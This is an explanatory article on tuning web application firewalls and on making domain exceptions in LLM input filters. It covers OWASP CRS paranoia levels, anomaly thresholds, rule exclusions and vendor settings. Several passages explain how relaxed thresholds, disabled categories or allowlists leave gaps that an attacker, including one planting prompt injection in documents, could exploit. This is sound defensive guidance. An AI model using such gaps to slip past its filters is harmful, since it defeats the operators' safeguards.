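# What web application firewall tuning teaches about domain exceptions in LLM input filters

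## Web request filters, prompt filters and why both need exceptions

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests to a web application and blocks those that look like attacks. An LLM input filter does a similar job for a large language model (LLM), inspecting text before the model acts on it. Both sometimes block legitimate requests. When this happens often enough, the operator makes an exception for an application, field or group of users, and the filter then checks that traffic less strictly. WAF operators have made such exceptions for two decades and have written a good deal about how they go wrong. Operators of LLM input filters, which are much newer, now face the same decision.

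### How a firewall judges a web request

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a foundation that works on web software security. Its archived wiki page *Web Application Firewall* defines a WAF as a firewall that applies a set of rules to an HTTP conversation, the exchange of messages between a browser and a server. The rules generally cover common attacks such as SQL injection, where the attacker enters database commands in a form field, and cross-site scripting, where the attacker plants code that runs in another visitor's browser. Unlike an ordinary proxy, which protects the people browsing, a WAF protects the server. Fitting a WAF to a particular application can take a lot of work.

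ModSecurity is an open-source engine that inspects both web requests and responses. According to OWASP, businesses, governments, internet providers and commercial firewall vendors use it on millions of domains. The security company Trustwave handed the project over to OWASP in January 2024, which ended a long uncertainty about its future, according to OWASP CRS (2024). ModSecurity only executes rules, so operators also need a set of rules to run. Many load the Core Rule Set (CRS), OWASP's free collection of generic attack-detection rules for ModSecurity and compatible firewalls. OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* says the rules aim, among other things, to minimize false positives, which are legitimate requests (or, for an LLM, legitimate prompts) that the filter flags as attacks. The installation guide still warns that the rules typically need some tuning for each site.

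A rule has four parts, which OWASP CRS's *Making Rules* shows with a simple example. The first is the place to look, here the address the visitor requested. The second is the comparison, here whether that address equals "/index.php". The third is a clean-up step before the comparison, here converting all letters to lower case, because the same text can be written in many ways. The fourth is the action to take on a match, here denying the request. Real rules have the same four parts, but their writers can choose from about 105 places to look and 36 kinds of comparison. A rule either matches or doesn't, and anyone who reads the rule language can work out why.

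Most CRS rules add points to a request's running total, the anomaly score, when they match, rather than blocking the request themselves. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* lists 5 points for a critical rule, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. After all the request rules have run, the firewall denies the request if its score has reached a threshold, which is 5 by default. OWASP CRS (2026) confirmed in April that version 4 of the rule set left both the points and the threshold settings unchanged.

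When a browser submits a form, it sends a Content-Length header that gives the number of bytes the server should expect. One CRS rule matches if this header contains anything but digits. The rule is rated critical, so a request with a word in that header gets 5 points. That reaches the threshold of 5, so the firewall blocks the request even if no other rule matches. A request that matches only a single notice rule gets 2 points and goes through to the application.

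An operator who finds this too strict can raise the threshold, but the filter may then miss attacks that few rules cover. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real attack of that type easily scores 15 or 20, and a filter with a threshold of 10 would still block it. A rare protocol attack may have only one rule that detects it and so score only 5. Any threshold above 5 then lets it through as a false negative, an attack that the filter does not flag. The OWASP CRS project therefore advises operators to raise the threshold only temporarily, during tuning, and criticizes some vendors, including Cloudflare, for shipping the rule set with a default far above its own.

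### What changes when the input is a prompt

Input filters for LLMs look for harmful subject matter and for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the deployer's. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that runs each prompt through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades what it finds as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft has separate yes-or-no classifiers for prompt injection.

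Prompt filters also use pattern rules. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a classifier. The system first checks the prompt against a library of known attack phrasings, much like firewall rules. Then the classifier, a small model trained on examples of harmless and hostile prompts, scores how likely the prompt is to be an attack, from 0 to 1, and the system treats any score above a threshold as suspicious. The patterns are quick and precise on catalogued attacks but miss reworded ones. The classifier catches more of the reworded attacks, but it gives a likelihood rather than a definite match.

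Cloudflare has built a prompt filter into its WAF, so one rule editor now handles both web requests and prompts. According to Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, the filter scores each prompt from 1 to 99, with lower scores being more suspicious, the reverse of the CRS. Cloudflare prefers a score to a yes-or-no answer because some prompts are ambiguous. For example, a harmless request for creative writing can resemble an injection attempt. Blocking only prompts that score below 20 affects fewer legitimate users than blocking everything below 50, but misses subtler attacks. Cloudflare suggests 30 as a good balance for most applications.

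The CRS and a classifier both produce numeric scores, but only the CRS anomaly score can be broken down into individual rules. If a request scores 5, the log gives the rule's identifier, the field in which it matched and the text that triggered it, and the operator can switch off exactly that combination. With a classifier's score of 18, the operator can't remove the part that came from the word "overdose". The operator can only move the threshold, switch off a whole category or keep some of the text away from the filter, and each of these is less precise than a firewall exception. The classifier may also change without any action by the operator. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* states that AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters and that the updates apply automatically.

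The input filter is only one of several checks. In Amazon's system, the prompt goes to this filter first. If the filter blocks it, the user gets a message prewritten by the operator, and the system discards whatever the model produced. If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse to answer, since developers train most models to refuse certain requests. An output filter then checks the answer before the user sees it. The CRS also has two stages, with a separate score and threshold for the web application's responses. For agents, which are models that can operate other software, Microsoft also checks the call that the agent is about to make to a tool and the data that the tool returns. These checks matter because a filter on the user's message alone doesn't check the documents that the system fetches afterwards, where Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant instructions.

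Relaxing the input filter does not remove all protection, because the model may still refuse and the output filter may still catch the answer. But because the input filter runs first, a false positive there keeps the prompt from reaching the model, which has better judgement. This matters even for questions that deserve a refusal. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of risky medical questions, found that adding a filter made refusals less useful, because the filter returned a bare rejection where the model by itself could give the patient some clinical guidance along with the refusal.

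### Why legitimate input sets off the alarm

The standard firewall example is a blog that runs on WordPress. WordPress lets bloggers format their posts with HTML tags, which mark text as a heading or as bold, and it keeps a list of permitted tags that security researchers have studied closely and consider safe. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* describes what happens when such a blog sits behind the CRS at the second of its four strictness levels. When a blogger submits a post with a heading, a rule against cross-site scripting matches the HTML tag in the field that carries the post. The rule is critical, so the request reaches 5 points, and the firewall may well block a harmless post such as "Welcome to my blog".

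The rule has worked as intended. HTML in a form field is often a sign of an attack, and a fresh CRS installation has no information about the application behind it. The operator does, and can write an entry that exempts this one field from this one rule. The rule still checks every other field, and the other rules still check the blog post. But this rule no longer checks that field for HTML tags, so it wouldn't catch anything that got through a gap in WordPress's own list.

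OWASP CRS lists several harms from leaving false positives in place. People who see too many false alarms stop reading alarms and miss real attacks. Blocked customers complain, and management presses the security team to disable the rules or remove the firewall. A less obvious harm is that the firewall logs the text that triggered each alarm. If a user's password happens to resemble a system command, it ends up unencrypted in the log file at every login.

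A hospital poses the same problem for a prompt filter as the blog does for a web request filter. *Aletheia* is an assistant that suggests diagnoses to clinicians in places with few resources, and its developers regard a wrong drug dose as the most harmful thing it could produce. *Aletheia* (2026) explains that ordinary code therefore screens the clinician's text before it reaches the model and refuses requests for doses. The screen refuses text only if it contains both a word that marks a hazard and a word that marks a request. Refusing any text that mentions a drug and a quantity would block routine clinical notes, such as one saying that the patient got 500 mg of an antibiotic at six this morning and giving the latest kidney results. On 21 test inputs, the screen refused 9, passed 12 and made no mistakes, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

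A hospital pharmacy might run an assistant specifically to answer pharmacists' questions about doses. The wording that *Aletheia* has to refuse would be routine there. Because the text is identical in both cases, reading it more carefully can't distinguish them. They differ in who is asking and what the system is for, and a general-purpose filter has no access to that information, just as the CRS has no access to WordPress's list of tags.

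In November 2025, Müller (2025), a developer of dictation software for doctors, reported in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that the filter kept blocking notes by psychologists and psychiatrists as self-harm content, although assessing the risk of self-harm is routine in their work. He had already adjusted the filter settings and asked for an official exception, and was now asking again for a full one. Such notes can fit two of Microsoft's severity levels because they are medical texts full of personal experiences. Microsoft places medical uses of self-harm vocabulary at the "safe" level, which the filter never blocks, but puts personal experiences of self-harm, including seeking professional help, at "low", which it blocks on a strict setting. Microsoft advises customers with too many false positives to consider whether medical material needs its own content policy.

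The problem is not new, and users don't always complain about it. The 2024 hospital study *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* used GPT-4 to read 200 emergency department notes through Microsoft's cloud. The content filter blocked 3 of the notes, and the study excluded them from its results.

### Few attacks, many false alarms

Because attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, even a small error rate, such as three notes in 200, can produce more false alarms than real detections. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts.

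| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 100 | 989,010 |

The filter raises 10,890 alarms, of which 900, or about 8%, are real. Someone who reviews them one by one will look at about eleven harmless prompts for every attack. Catching more attacks hardly changes this, since even a filter that caught all 1,000 would have only 9% real alarms. Reducing false positives helps much more. If the filter flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, there would be 999 false alarms and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

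An exception is an easy way to get part of that improvement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital sends 20,000 of the million prompts and accounts for half the false alarms, because its staff write about doses and overdoses all day. The operator exempts the hospital from the filter, and 4,995 false alarms disappear. If attacks are spread evenly over the traffic, the hospital's share is 20, of which the filter would have caught 18. The service now misses 118 attacks a day instead of 100, and 15% of its alarms are real, up from 8%. On these figures, most operators would grant the exception.

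The weak point is the assumption that attacks are spread evenly, because attackers choose where to attack. An attacker who learns that the hospital's prompts go unchecked, and who can get hold of a hospital account or plant text in a document that the hospital's assistant reads, has good reason to use that route. The filter's 90% catch rate does not apply to those attacks. The risk of an exception therefore depends much more on who could exploit it in the future than on the traffic that currently passes through it.

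### Domain exceptions

A domain exception is a setting that relaxes an LLM input filter for one application, subject area, part of the prompt or group of users. Its scope is the set of inputs and checks it covers. Exempting a hospital from every check is an exception with a very wide scope. A narrower exception would let only the hospital's pharmacists ask about doses and keep the check for prompt injection on, and it would remove many of the same false alarms.

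Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* include a case from finance in which a bank's staff need to give an AI assistant card and account numbers, but outsiders should not. The rule blocks prompts that contain such numbers unless they come from the company's own network. This one-line exception lets staff do their work, but it also trusts anyone else on that network, including an intruder, and its wording doesn't make that obvious. Cloudflare suggests adding a stronger proof of identity.

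For this rule, the blog field and the hospital, what does each exception leave unchecked, including things its author did not anticipate? And what have web firewall operators learned about keeping that unchecked part small?

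## What the firewall manuals prescribe: strictness levels and rule exclusions

Operators of the Core Rule Set control what goes unchecked by choosing how many rules run and by switching off particular rules where they cause false positives. The project's documentation covers both methods at length, as do the tutorials of Christian Folini, one of the project's maintainers. These texts are good evidence of what experienced practitioners advise, but they contain no measurements of whether ordinary sites follow the advice or how many attacks it stops.

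### Four levels of strictness

The paranoia level (PL) is a setting from 1 to 4 that controls how many rules run. Each level adds stricter rules to those below it. The table combines descriptions from OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* with answers from the OWASP CRS FAQ.

| Level | What it adds | Suggested use | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL 1 (default) | Most of the core rules | Any web server on the internet | Rare |
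| PL 2 | Many more rules against SQL injection and cross-site scripting | Sites with real user data, such as an ordinary online shop | Some |
| PL 3 | Rules for less common attacks, tighter limits on special characters | Online banking | Many |
| PL 4 | Still tighter limits on special characters | An organization's "crown jewels" | Very many |

One family of rules counts special characters, such as square brackets, colons and asterisks, which can be a sign of SQL injection. According to Folini's netnea tutorial, *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, the basic rule at PL 2 looks for 12 of them, a stricter copy at PL 3 looks for 6, and the copy at PL 4 matches after the second. The publishing system Drupal puts square brackets in the names of its form fields, so one pair is enough to trigger the PL 4 rule on a harmless request.

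In a 2021 post on the OWASP CRS blog, Folini suggests that companies write down a minimum paranoia level (PL) for each kind of data. A service with no personal data gets PL 1, one with names and addresses gets PL 2, and one with financial or similarly sensitive data gets PL 3. He says this scheme has worked for him in larger companies. He adds that a security officer who demands PL 4 must also provide many weeks of staff time for tuning. Otherwise management may turn the rule set off, which leaves the site less protected than it would have been at PL 1.

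### Why CRS 3 introduced the levels

CRS 2 had no such levels, and its default rules caused many complaints. *OWASP Core Rule Set 3.0.0 (Final) release*, the version 3.0.0 announcement now hosted by the security company LevelBlue, explains that false positives had kept both new users and very large ones from putting the rules into production quickly. Folini led the work on a remedy. Some rules that CRS 2 ran by default moved to PL 2, which operators must choose to enable. The project tells former CRS 2 users to expect about as many false positives at PL 2 as they had before. The default therefore produced fewer false positives partly because it checked less, although the team also rewrote problem rules to be more precise.

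The maintainers relied mostly on memory to decide which rules to move. Their 2016 working page, on the archived OWASP wiki, lists each candidate with remarks such as "frequently false positives". Folini remembered frequent false positives from the rule that matches HTML tags, the same one that stops the harmless WordPress post, but his colleague Walter Hop remembered few. They moved the rule to the stricter set anyway.

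When Folini proposed the design in netnea's *OWASP ModSecurity Core Rules Paranoia Mode*, he acknowledged that a rule's level should depend on how many false positives it causes on a representative collection of legitimate requests, but nobody had such a collection. The maintainers would assign each rule to the level that seemed right and see how it went. This was also why he wanted several levels instead of an on/off switch. Moving a rule to another level in a later version is easy, whereas replacing a switch with levels would have been painful for users. He suggested a scale from 0 to 40, and the project settled on 1 to 4.

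A checklist on the OWASP wiki advises maintainers to weigh a rule's false positives against how common and severe the attack is, and whether any other rule detects it, before moving the rule to a higher strictness level. One suggested way to find false positives is to search for exceptions that operators have already written for the rule. The maintainer can make the rule more specific, or leave a milder version at the lower level and move the original up. If neither works, and the rule is only moderately useful, the maintainer moves the whole rule up. The checklist states the consequence: "We will have to accept that novice users won't be protected."

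### Why the threshold stays at 5

Some operators raise the threshold to 10 to reduce false positives and run paranoia level 3 to compensate, because they expect more rules to produce higher scores.

Folini has seen installations like this and points out that raising the level doesn't help block attacks that only one rule detects. His example is an attack on mail servers that the project planned to detect with a single 5-point rule. With a threshold of 10, the firewall would never block it, even at PL 3, unless an unrelated rule also matched. OWASP CRS therefore recommends that every site use a threshold of 5 and adjust only the level to its needs.

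The rule set's configuration file includes a small diagram that labels the four combinations of threshold and level. In *crs-setup.conf.example*, the copy that the Linux distribution Debian ships with CRS 3.3.8, a low threshold with a low level is a "standard site" and a low threshold with a high level is a "high security site". The two combinations with a high threshold are a "fresh site" and an "experimental site", which both sound temporary.

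### How a site moves up a level

Suppose a site runs at PL 1 with a threshold of 5 and a handful of exclusions, and its owner wants to move to PL 2. If the owner changes only the level, the new rules will block some legitimate users the same day. Raising the threshold for a few weeks would avoid that, but it would let through attacks that the site used to stop. OWASP CRS calls this bad practice and describes a safer way.

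1. The operator leaves the blocking level at 1 and sets a second level, the executing level, to 2. The PL 2 rules now run in log-only mode, which means that they check live traffic and record their verdicts without blocking anything. Their points don't count towards the threshold.
2. The operator reads the log, works out which alarms are false and writes exclusions for them.
3. When the false alarms have stopped, the operator raises the blocking level to 2.

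The site keeps its old protection throughout, but running the extra rules in log-only mode takes as much computing time as enforcing them.

In CRS 4, the blocking level is `tx.blocking_paranoia_level` and the executing level is `tx.detection_paranoia_level`. The second setting was renamed from `tx.executing_paranoia_level`, which is in the CRS 3.3.8 file, although OWASP CRS (2026) described it in April as new in CRS 4. A rename also fits the OWASP CRS (2022) announcement of the first CRS 4 release candidate and netnea's upgrade instructions. The manual's page on paranoia levels still has the CRS 3 name for the blocking level, so an operator who copies the setting from there into CRS 4 will use the wrong name.

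CRS 4 also makes the second step easier. CRS 3 reported only the requests it blocked. By default, CRS 4 reports every request that scores above zero, even if it stays below the blocking threshold, and counts points from log-only rules in a separate score. The operator can see which legitimate requests came close to being blocked before any user is affected.

### Different levels for different visitors

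A site could also run different levels for different visitors. Folini discusses two versions in his 2021 post. In one, visitors from the region where most customers live get PL 1 and everyone else gets PL 2. Requests from far away, which are more suspicious for a local business, then face more rules, while customers on holiday can still use the site.

Folini has heard of sites that do this successfully but has never run one himself. He objects that the staff will tune away false positives at PL 1, where the customers are, and neglect PL 2, where they expect attackers. A customer who travels abroad then runs into false positives that nobody has dealt with. If the staff do tune PL 2 properly, they might as well run it for everybody. The scheme has another problem, which Folini doesn't raise. It is in effect an exception for local visitors, so it also covers local attackers.

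In the other version, everyone starts at PL 1, and a visitor who triggers any rule gets PL 2 from then on. The firewall has to remember visitors between requests, which can be troublesome on busy sites. The operator also has to be certain that PL 1 produces no false positives, or innocent visitors will end up at the stricter level. But an operator that certain could treat anyone who triggers a rule as an attacker and simply block all their further requests. Folini has done that in production and found it highly effective.

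### The grid of exclusions

A rule exclusion is a configuration entry that turns off a firewall rule, either entirely or only for a named page, field or condition. The operator chooses when the exclusion applies and how much of the rule it turns off. The examples in the table come from the OWASP CRS manual.

| | Whole rule or category | One named field |
|---|---|---|
| At start-up, for all requests | A site that doesn't use the PHP language removes a rule against PHP attacks | The HTML tag rule ignores the field `wp_post` |
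| Per request, if a condition holds | One page has a quirk that its developers can't fix, and the rule that objects to it doesn't run there | On the page for new posts, a cross-site scripting rule ignores the text field |

The firewall applies a start-up exclusion once, when it loads its configuration. A per-request exclusion is a rule that checks each request and switches off another rule if a condition holds, which takes a little computing time on every request. The condition can be based on the page, the sender's network address, a header or even the day of the week, and operators can combine several. An exclusion may do nothing if it is in the wrong place in the configuration. Start-up exclusions have to come after the CRS because they remove rules that must already exist, while per-request exclusions have to come before it because they must act before the rule runs.

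ModSecurity can't always apply the narrowest exclusion an operator can describe. Some rules consist of several linked tests, and the operator can exempt a field only from the first. If that doesn't stop the false positive, the operator may have to exclude the whole rule. Per-request exclusions also can't match field names by pattern, which is a problem when an application generates random names. Folini, a maintainer, ran into this with Drupal's session cookies and exempted all cookies from the rule because he believed ModSecurity offered nothing narrower. According to the manual, start-up exclusions do accept patterns, so he could probably have exempted only the session cookies. Operators with less experience of the software may miss this option too.

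Excluding rules by tag needs particular care. Each rule has tags for the attack type, programming language and platform it concerns, and one exclusion can remove every rule with a given tag. Some general tags cover hundreds of rules. The exclusion also treats the tag as a search pattern, so "injection" removes the rules tagged for generic injection along with those tagged for PHP injection.

Most of the manual's examples depend on an assumption about the application. One example removes all the SQL injection rules because none of the services behind the firewall uses SQL. If a developer adds a SQL database a year later, the firewall will not flag the outdated exclusion, and the developer may not know that it exists. For popular applications such as WordPress, the project's volunteers write the exclusions and publish them as packages, which became separate plugins in CRS 4 (OWASP CRS, 2026).

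### From a log line to a narrow exclusion

When the CRS blocks the WordPress post with a heading in it, the log entry has nearly everything the operator needs. It contains the rule's number (941320), its description (a possible cross-site scripting attack through an HTML tag), the text that matched (`<h1>`) and the field where the rule found it (`wp_post`). It also includes the severity, the paranoia level, the website and the page.

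The operator first has to decide whether the alarm is really false. Here it is, since WordPress has its own list of permitted tags. Going back to PL 1 would get rid of the alarm, but also of every other PL 2 rule. Removing rule 941320 would be better, but the rule causes no other trouble and still protects the other fields. So the manual's solution exempts only the one field:

`SecRuleUpdateTargetById 941320 "!ARGS:wp_post"`

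`ARGS` is ModSecurity's name for the fields that a visitor submits, and the exclamation mark means "except". This is a start-up exclusion, so it covers any field called `wp_post` on any page behind the firewall, including pages in other applications. In May, OWASP CRS (2026) recommended limiting exclusions to one path as well as one field. In its example, a cross-site scripting rule skips the field `content` when a text editor saves a document, but still checks fields of that name everywhere else. This exclusion would still cover a page that developers later add under the same path, because its condition tests only how the address begins.

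The project strongly discourages editing rule 941320 to stop it from matching headings, because the next update overwrites the edited file and the operator has to redo the change by hand, which is tedious and invites mistakes. Exclusions sit outside the rule files and survive updates. They also give operators a list of what they have chosen not to check, whereas edits would be scattered through thousands of lines of rules.

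That list is useful only if people can understand it later. Folini advises operators to put a comment with every exclusion that names the rule, because few people know the rule numbers by heart. Noting why the rule was excluded would help even more. OWASP CRS suggests that a site upgrading from CRS 3 to CRS 4 discard its old exclusions and start again if nobody remembers what many of them were for. Keeping them saves work, but some probably weaken detection without still being needed.

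The maintainers disagree about whether to write an exclusion when the application could be changed instead. The OWASP CRS project prefers to fix the application where possible. For example, some programs send an unusual header that the firewall blocks, and a setting can turn the header off. Folini has found that asking developers to change their software leads to long arguments and seldom works. Both may be right, since changing a setting is much less work than rewriting a form.

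### Starting high and tuning in rounds

A new installation can produce thousands of false alarms, and an operator who deals with them in the order they arrive may never finish. Folini recommends putting the firewall in blocking mode on the first day but setting the threshold to 10,000, a score no request will reach. The operator then looks at the requests with the highest scores, writes exclusions for the rules behind them and lowers the threshold, typically to 100, then 50, 20, 10 and finally 5. Folini starts this cautiously because he has seen many sites switch off a new firewall after a single false positive blocked an important customer.

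His tutorial demonstrates the method on 10,000 harmless requests. He set up a Drupal site at PL 4, left out the exclusion package, published articles about SQL injection and then searched them for SQL commands. This setup is close to the worst case for a firewall, and the requests triggered more than 28,000 false alarms. He tuned the site in four rounds and replayed the same requests after each one.

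| Round | Requests with no alarm | Highest score | Average score | Threshold after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,014 | 171 | 12.6 | 100 |
| 2 | 8,612 | 60 | 1.6 | 50 |
| 3 | 9,535 | 10 | 0.17 | 10 |
| 4 | 9,571 | 5 | 0.14 | 5 |

After the fourth round, there were no alarms left. The first round removed most of the alarms, although Folini looked at only the seven requests that scored 144 or more. Five rules were responsible for those scores, and the same rules caused most of the other alarms. He estimates that the whole exercise takes about an hour. Tuning a real site at PL 4 can take many weeks because its traffic is far more varied than a replayed browsing session.

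Some of the exclusions that achieved this are broad. Folini removed three rules completely. He had first excluded one of them for a single field on a single page, but removed it everywhere when the same false positive turned up on other fields. He also turned off every SQL injection rule for the site's search field. He acknowledges that this could let SQL injection through, but argues that Drupal is mature software and someone would have found such an obvious hole long ago. For the password fields, he turned off all the rules against application attacks, since a good password can look like almost anything and Drupal scrambles it before use.

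Every request in the exercise was harmless, so the results show how quickly tuning can remove false alarms but not how many attacks the tuned firewall would miss. On a live site, the operator also has to tell false alarms from real ones. Folini suggests tuning on traffic from known addresses or logged-in users, or on a test system that outsiders can't reach. He learned this in a workshop, when a logged alarm he was using to demonstrate an exclusion turned out to come from a real attack.

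OWASP CRS endorses the method for new installations, even though it tells operators not to raise the threshold when they move up a level. A new installation can start at a threshold of 10,000 because it has no protection to lose yet, whereas raising the threshold on a tuned site would remove protection it already has. Folini's blocking mode is also closer to log-only mode than the name suggests, since he says that a threshold above 10 doesn't really stop attackers.

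A site replacing CRS 3 with CRS 4 already has protection that it could lose during the switch. The OWASP CRS project therefore prefers to send a copy of the site's traffic to a second firewall, which runs the new rules in log-only mode while the old one keeps blocking. It recommends running this trial for one or two weeks, or at least two if the operator starts without any exclusions. The trial reveals only the false positives that people happen to trigger, so someone has to test rarely used administrative pages by hand.

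Folini concedes that every exclusion makes the site less secure, but he calls turning off one rule out of about 200 "the best of all the bad solutions" and having no firewall the worst. Raising the threshold leaves the alarms in the log and lets attackers through, and lowering the paranoia level removes dozens of rules at once.

### Counting what an exclusion removes

The number of checks an exclusion removes depends on its scope. For example, a hypothetical firewall that runs 200 rules on each of an application's 400 input fields makes 80,000 checks.

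| Exclusion | Checks removed | Share of all checks |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, for one field | 1 | about 0.001% |
| A category of 50 rules, for one field | 50 | about 0.06% |
| One rule, everywhere | 400 | 0.5% |
| A category of 50 rules, everywhere | 20,000 | 25% |

All four would fix a false positive that one rule causes in one field, and the user who complained wouldn't notice any difference. The widest is also among the easiest to write. In the manual, removing all SQL injection rules from a site takes two words, while exempting one field on one page from one rule takes seven lines. An operator in a hurry has good reason to choose the shorter one. Before an upgrade that netnea (2026) describes, the operator had to remove exclusions that were too broad.

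Wide exclusions also grow without anyone editing them. If the developers add 100 fields to the application, the exclusion for 50 rules everywhere removes 25,000 checks instead of 20,000. If the CRS project also adds 10 rules to the category, that exclusion removes 30,000 checks, while the exclusion for one rule and one field still removes one.

The count gives every check equal weight, but some matter more than others. If an application has no database, the 20,000 checks for SQL injection protect very little. A single check may matter a great deal if it is the only one that detects a serious attack on an exposed field. Raising the threshold also leaves the count unchanged. At a threshold of 10, the firewall still performs all 80,000 checks, but it no longer blocks a request that fails only one.

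## How AI input filters are configured to make exceptions

A firewall exclusion names a rule and a field, but most prompt filters have neither, so their operators make exceptions in other ways. They can raise a threshold, switch off a harm category, list permitted text, leave part of the prompt unscanned, give one application its own policy, or write instructions for a model that judges the input. Vendors' documentation describes these settings at length but doesn't show how customers use them.

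Six products show the range of ways to configure exceptions. Azure content filters, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor are part of the large cloud platforms. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for developers adding checks to their own applications. Lakera Guard is a commercial filter that the security company Check Point now documents as AI Guardrails. Cisco's DefenseClaw checks the prompts and tool calls of AI agents.

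### Default settings

Before relaxing a filter, an operator has to know whether a higher setting makes it stricter or more lenient, because vendors differ. "High" is the most lenient of Microsoft's three ordinary settings but the strictest of Amazon's.

| Filter | What the scale measures | Laxest to strictest | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure content filters | Severity | High, medium, low | Medium |
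| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence | Low, medium, high | In the web console, medium for harmful content and high for prompt attacks |
| Google Model Armor | Confidence | High, medium and above, low and above | Google suggests high for hate and harassment, medium for prompt injection |
| Check Point AI Guardrails | Confidence | L1, L2, L3, L4 | L4 |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Severity | Critical, high, medium, low | High or critical, depending on the page |

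By default, Azure blocks text graded medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. The check for direct prompt attacks, part of Prompt Shields, is also on, but the check for attacks hidden in documents is off. Microsoft's documentation reverses the severity scale in two places. A table in its overview labels the low threshold "least restrictive", although that threshold blocks the most. In its best practices, Microsoft advises operators to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, which, taken literally, would give them the laxest setting.

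Programmers who set up Bedrock through its API must choose a filter strength because AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* lists it as a required field. The console defaults in the table come from Turbot's third-party page, *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*. Google's suggestions come from Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Cisco's *Tuning* lists high as the level at which DefenseClaw starts blocking, but its *Defaults* lists critical, so an operator should check the installed file.

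Check Point's *AI Guardrails* describes its four levels as in line with the OWASP CRS paranoia levels, but they work differently. A higher CRS level adds rules, whereas a higher Check Point level lowers the confidence the same detector needs to report something. The defaults are also at opposite ends. The CRS starts at its most lenient level, so many operators will never need to change it. Check Point starts its customers at a level it expects to produce more false positives, which gives them an immediate reason to relax it.

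NeMo Guardrails has no common scale and runs only the input checks that the operator lists. NVIDIA's *Complete Configuration Reference* shows an empty list as the default. Leaving the jailbreak check off the list has the same effect as exempting the application from that check, and nobody can tell from the list whether the omission was deliberate.

### A higher threshold

Microsoft's harm classifiers grade how harmful a text is, while Amazon, Google and Check Point let operators set how confident the filter must be in a detection. Check Point says its confidence levels are unrelated to the severity of the threat.

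Suppose a pharmacist asks the hospital pharmacy's assistant how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a patient with liver disease, and Azure grades the question as medium for self-harm. The narrowest threshold change that lets the question through raises the self-harm threshold from medium to high, for prompts only, on the pharmacy's own deployment (a model that a customer has set up under its own name and settings). The other harm categories, the check for prompt attacks and the output filter stay as they were. The output filter may therefore still block the answer, which discusses the same doses.

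Microsoft's medium severity level includes wishes and personal experiences concerning suicide, which psychiatrists have to write down, but also requests for self-harm instructions and bullying that encourages self-harm. The threshold can't separate them, so a filter that allows the first also allows the rest. Microsoft grades searching for methods that lead to death as high, so a pharmacist who asks about a fatal dose might still be blocked.

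Raising the confidence threshold can also fail the hospital. A pharmacist's question may get a high confidence score because it is plainly worded, while a disguised harmful request gets a lower one. The higher threshold would then let the disguised request through and still block the pharmacist's question.

Some thresholds have no obvious meaning. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, the thresholds for a simple jailbreak check are 89.79 and 1845.65. They apply to measures based on perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. A list of drug abbreviations could look unusual by that standard, but the operator would have to test a threshold of 2,000 to know what it would admit.

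### A category switched off

If adjusting the threshold doesn't help, the operator can switch off the whole category. On Azure, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, or to let them report without blocking. Microsoft accepts applications only from what it calls managed customers, and according to *Configure content filters*, it is currently not possible to become one. A hospital without that status can raise the self-harm threshold to high but no further. Müller, the developer of dictation software for doctors, had asked for this kind of full exception.

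Any customer, however, may turn off Prompt Shields. The pharmacy therefore can't turn off the check that interferes with its work, but it can turn off one it ought to keep. An operator under pressure to make an assistant work may be tempted to turn off whatever checks it can.

Bedrock has filters for sexual content, violence, hate, insults, misconduct and prompt attacks, but none specifically for self-harm. The pharmacy would first have to find out which filter flags dose questions. If it is the misconduct filter, the exception covers every other kind of misconduct too. The operator also has to distinguish two settings that can be "none", which AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes. Setting the strength to none applies no filtering, while setting the action to none keeps the filter running and returns what it finds without blocking the prompt, which is much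 better for an exception.

In Model Armor, the pharmacy could switch off the dangerous content filter for prompts and leave the rest on. That filter covers text that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities, a much broader subject than medicine doses. Google lets customers turn off every content filter except the one for child sexual abuse material.

### A list of permitted text

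An allowlist lets the operator specify the text to permit. In Lakera Guard, the operator adds the whole of a wrongly flagged prompt to the list, and the filter then passes anything that matches it almost exactly. Each entry covers little text, but Lakera's *Allow and Deny Lists* explains that it overrides every detector and the list of forbidden text.

The pharmacy could use this for a question that its software sends in the same words every morning. It would not work for free conversation, since the next pharmacist will name another drug and phrase the question differently. Lakera warns that overrides can create security loopholes and recommends them only as a temporary measure until it has updated its models. The customer must then remember to delete the entry.

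DefenseClaw has a closer match to a firewall exclusion. In Cisco's *Suppressions*, an entry names one finding, such as a suspected phone number, and a pattern for values to ignore. In Cisco's example, the filter ignores ten-digit numbers that are plausible Unix timestamps, which computers commonly use to record the time. A hospital could do the same for patient record numbers that look like phone numbers. The filter would still check other phone numbers, but would miss any with the same format as a record number.

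This works because a phone number is a separate piece of text that the filter can extract and compare. It doesn't work for the dose question, which the filter flags because of the meaning of the whole sentence.

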